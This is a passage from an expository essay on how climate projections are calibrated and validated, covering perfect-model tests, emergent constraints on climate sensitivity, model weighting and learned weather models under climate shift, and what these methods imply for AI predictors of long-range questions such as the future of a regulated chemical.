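In *Calibrating Climate Change Time-Slice Projections with Estimates of Seasonal Forecast Reliability*, Matsueda, Weisheimer and Palmer (2016) tested the seasonal correction by running a Japanese model on a coarse grid of 180 kilometres and a fine grid of 20, and treating the fine version as the truth. They measured how reliable the coarse version's seasonal forecasts were for 1979–2003, then used the result to correct its rainfall probabilities for 2075–2099. The correction reduced the error in all 21 land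 regions, though not in every season, and by as much as 34% for dry summers around the Mediterranean.

Those results overstate the benefit of the correction, because the researchers chose how much of it to apply in each region by finding the amount that brought the projections closest to the simulated truth. They could also choose to apply none, so the error could not rise. The Mediterranean result is more convincing, because the full correction worked best there, and an analyst who applied it without knowing the simulated truth would have got the same 34%. But the reliability of a region's seasonal forecasts did not seem to predict how much the correction helped.

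A perfect-model test also can't reveal errors that the models share. The two versions here had most of their code in common, and the researchers gave both the same ocean temperatures. If both respond wrongly to carbon dioxide in the same way, the method passes the test even though it would fail for the real climate.

### Emergent constraints

Equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, differs widely between models, and nobody can measure it directly. Researchers can estimate it using an emergent constraint, which is a pattern across many models that links a quantity like this to something measurable today. They plot each model's sensitivity against the measurable quantity, fit a line, and read off the sensitivity that matches the real-world measurement.

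Peter Cox and colleagues proposed one in 2018 that uses the year-to-year variation in global temperature. A climate that returns slowly to normal after a random push should also warm more under a steady one. Williamson, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints*, give the measure as

Ψ = σ / √(−ln α),

where σ is the standard deviation of annual temperatures after removing the trend, and α is the correlation between one year and the next. In a simple physical model, sensitivity is proportional to Ψ divided by the strength of the random pushes from the weather. Across 16 models, Ψ and sensitivity had a correlation of 0.77, and the real-world value of Ψ implied a sensitivity of 2.8°C, give or take 0.6.

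The constraint mostly failed when tested on the next generation of models. Williamson and colleagues found that the pattern it relies on had a correlation of 0.66 in their sample of the older models and 0.31 in the newer ones. The method had assumed that the random pushes are unrelated to sensitivity. This held in the older models (a correlation of −0.09), but in the newer ones the pushes were weaker where sensitivity was higher (−0.58), which hid the pattern. Allowing for the pushes brings the pattern back, but estimates of their strength in the real world are too uncertain to give a new constraint.

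Other constraints weakened too. Schlund, Lauer and colleagues retested 11 of them in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5* (2020). Eight were statistically significant in the older models and five in the newer ones, where the resulting ranges for sensitivity were 51% wider on average. Five is still far more than chance would produce, and one constraint based on the seasonal behaviour of low clouds over the ocean did much better in the newer models. But all 11 had come with a physical explanation, so a plausible mechanism did not guarantee that a pattern would last. Schlund and colleagues suggest that the older models may have left out important processes, which made the patterns look stronger than they were.

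*Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) tries to repair the 2018 constraint by adding a second measure, which uses each model's temperature history to estimate how much the model warms in the 55 years after carbon dioxide doubles. In the newer models this recovers part of what Ψ misses, and it gives a sensitivity of about 3.0°C, with a 66% interval from 2.2 to 3.8°C. In the older models it adds little. The repair still has to be tested on the next generation of models, because it was made after the constraint failed and works mainly on the models that revealed the failure.

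### Giving less weight to models that warm too fast

The newer models' sensitivities run from 1.8 to 5.7°C, a wider range than before. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021) nevertheless narrowed its likely range to between 2.5 and 4°C. Earlier reports had mostly given the models equal weight when projecting temperature. The 2021 report combined their output with the observed warming and the assessed range for sensitivity, so the models that warm most had little influence on the headline figures.

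This resembles reweighting, except that the weights apply to models instead of questions. It assumes that a model which has warmed too fast so far will continue to, but there is evidence that recent warming is a biased guide. *Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity and Transient Climate Response biased low in historical simulations* applied the usual calculation to the simulated past of eight models whose long-run response is known, and the result was 12% too low. Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues (2024), in *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming and biased warming-based constraints*, argue that the pattern of ocean temperatures has temporarily slowed warming in the real world. If so, a model could look too hot partly for that reason. The ice-age test does not depend on that pattern, which is a good reason to use both tests.

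Leaving out the hottest models may also throw away useful information. Swaminathan, Schewe and colleagues argue in *Regional Impacts Poorly Constrained by Climate Sensitivity* (2024) that a model's sensitivity is a poor guide to its projections of floods, droughts and wildfires in a given region.

### Learned weather models in a warmer world

Recent weather models that learn from data instead of solving physics equations illustrate the difference between forecasting and projection. They can be excellent a few days ahead. But *WIND* (2026), citing earlier work by Rackow and colleagues, reports that a model started in a warmer climate than it trained on drifts back, over repeated steps, towards the climate of its training data. *WIND* avoids this drift by holding the global average at the warmer level.

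Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, treat climate change as covariate shift, since the laws of physics stay the same while the conditions change. They use the change between seasons as a stand-in for longer-term climate change. They trained up to 200 small neural networks per region to predict monthly rainfall, once on the cooler season and tested on the warmer one, and once on 1979–1988 and tested on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, the designs that performed better under the change of season also performed better in the later climate. In the fourth, the change in climate was too small relative to the change of season to rank the designs.

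They then trained 336 more advanced networks, each on a single season of simulated weather. The further the test season was from the training season, the larger the errors were relative to those of a network trained on the test season. For sunlight and heat reaching the ground, a simple physical formula with 38 adjustable numbers was the most robust to the change of season, but the least accurate in the season it was fitted to. A set of small networks, each handling either clear or cloudy skies with only the relevant inputs, was more robust than the other networks and more accurate than the formula in the training season.

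The choice of features also matters here. Warm air can hold more water, so absolute humidity will rise beyond anything in today's data, while relative humidity stays within familiar limits. *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering and evaluation* (2025) compares the two as inputs for this reason. *CERA* (2025) instead learns a suitable description of the atmosphere from present conditions and from conditions 4°C warmer, but is given the correct outputs only for the present. It matched or outperformed methods with expert-designed inputs. This is encouraging for anyone with many unanswered target questions, although *CERA* could rely on the same physics producing the outputs in both climates.

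### Does success under present conditions confirm a model for other conditions?

Stainforth and colleagues argued in 2007 that nobody can calibrate a model for the conditions that climate projections describe, or confirm that the method works there, because nobody has experienced that state of the climate. They would treat the spread of results across models as a lower bound on the uncertainty, not as a probability distribution.

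The philosopher Wendy Parker has argued that models should be judged by whether they are adequate for a particular purpose, such as projecting global warming to within half a degree. A successful test supports a model's adequacy only if an inadequate model would probably have failed. Suppose 90% of adequate models match the warming of the past century, but so do 60% of inadequate ones, because modellers adjusted them or because their errors cancel. A match then multiplies the odds that a model is adequate by only 1.5.

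One reply is that the models are based on physics as well as fitted to data. Energy is conserved in any climate, and physicists have measured in the laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs heat. RealClimate (2019) argues that because both very simple and complex models did well when old projections were checked, current ones are probably right "for mostly the right reasons". This is a good argument for global temperature, which depends closely on the planet's energy budget, but a much weaker one for regional rainfall, which depends on winds and clouds that models can only approximate.

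The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd and others also argue from the variety of the evidence. Laboratory physics, recent warming and the ice ages have different weaknesses as evidence, so estimates based on them would all be wrong in the same direction only by coincidence. How much the variety helps depends on how independent the errors are. If three estimates of climate sensitivity each have a standard error of 0.9°C and their errors are unrelated, their average has a standard error of 0.52°C. If half of the error variance is common to all three, the standard error of the average is 0.73°C, and adding more estimates of that kind could not bring it below 0.64°C.

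Stainforth's objection seems right about what a forecast record alone can show. Where the replies succeed, they rely on evidence from outside the record, and they justify confidence in only some of a model's projections.

### What an AI predictor has and lacks

| What climate scientists can use | What an AI predictor of social or technological questions has |
|---|---|
| Conservation laws that hold in any climate | Chemistry and physics for some questions, and arithmetic for others (everyone who will be 60 in forty years is already alive); nothing similar for what governments or inventors will do |
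| Tests of separate processes, such as clouds | Questions about intermediate steps, such as how fast a chemical breaks down, but no guarantee that the predictor's final answer depends on them |
| Dozens of models, though many share code | Several leading language models, which trained on much of the same text |
| Ancient climates as different from today as 2100 may be | History, which the predictor has usually read, outcomes included |
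| Projections from as long ago as 1970 | Almost no forecasts more than a few years old |

The regulator's chemical belongs partly in each column. It spreads through soil and builds up in the body according to stable laws, and toxicologists can test those steps one at a time. How much of it companies will make in thirty years and whether a government will ban it do not follow stable laws. Assuming that mechanisms stay the same is therefore much safer when predicting the chemical's spread and buildup than when predicting its production or regulation.

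Older chemicals, such as asbestos, could serve as analogues, since their harms took decades to appear and are now well documented. A fair test would require training a predictor only on text written before anyone knew about the harm, which would leave it with far less to learn from.

The correction for actual emissions is easier to copy. If the predictor records the chance of harm at several levels of exposure, as well as an overall figure, people looking back in ten or twenty years can tell whether it misjudged how harmful the chemical is or only how much of it the world would use.
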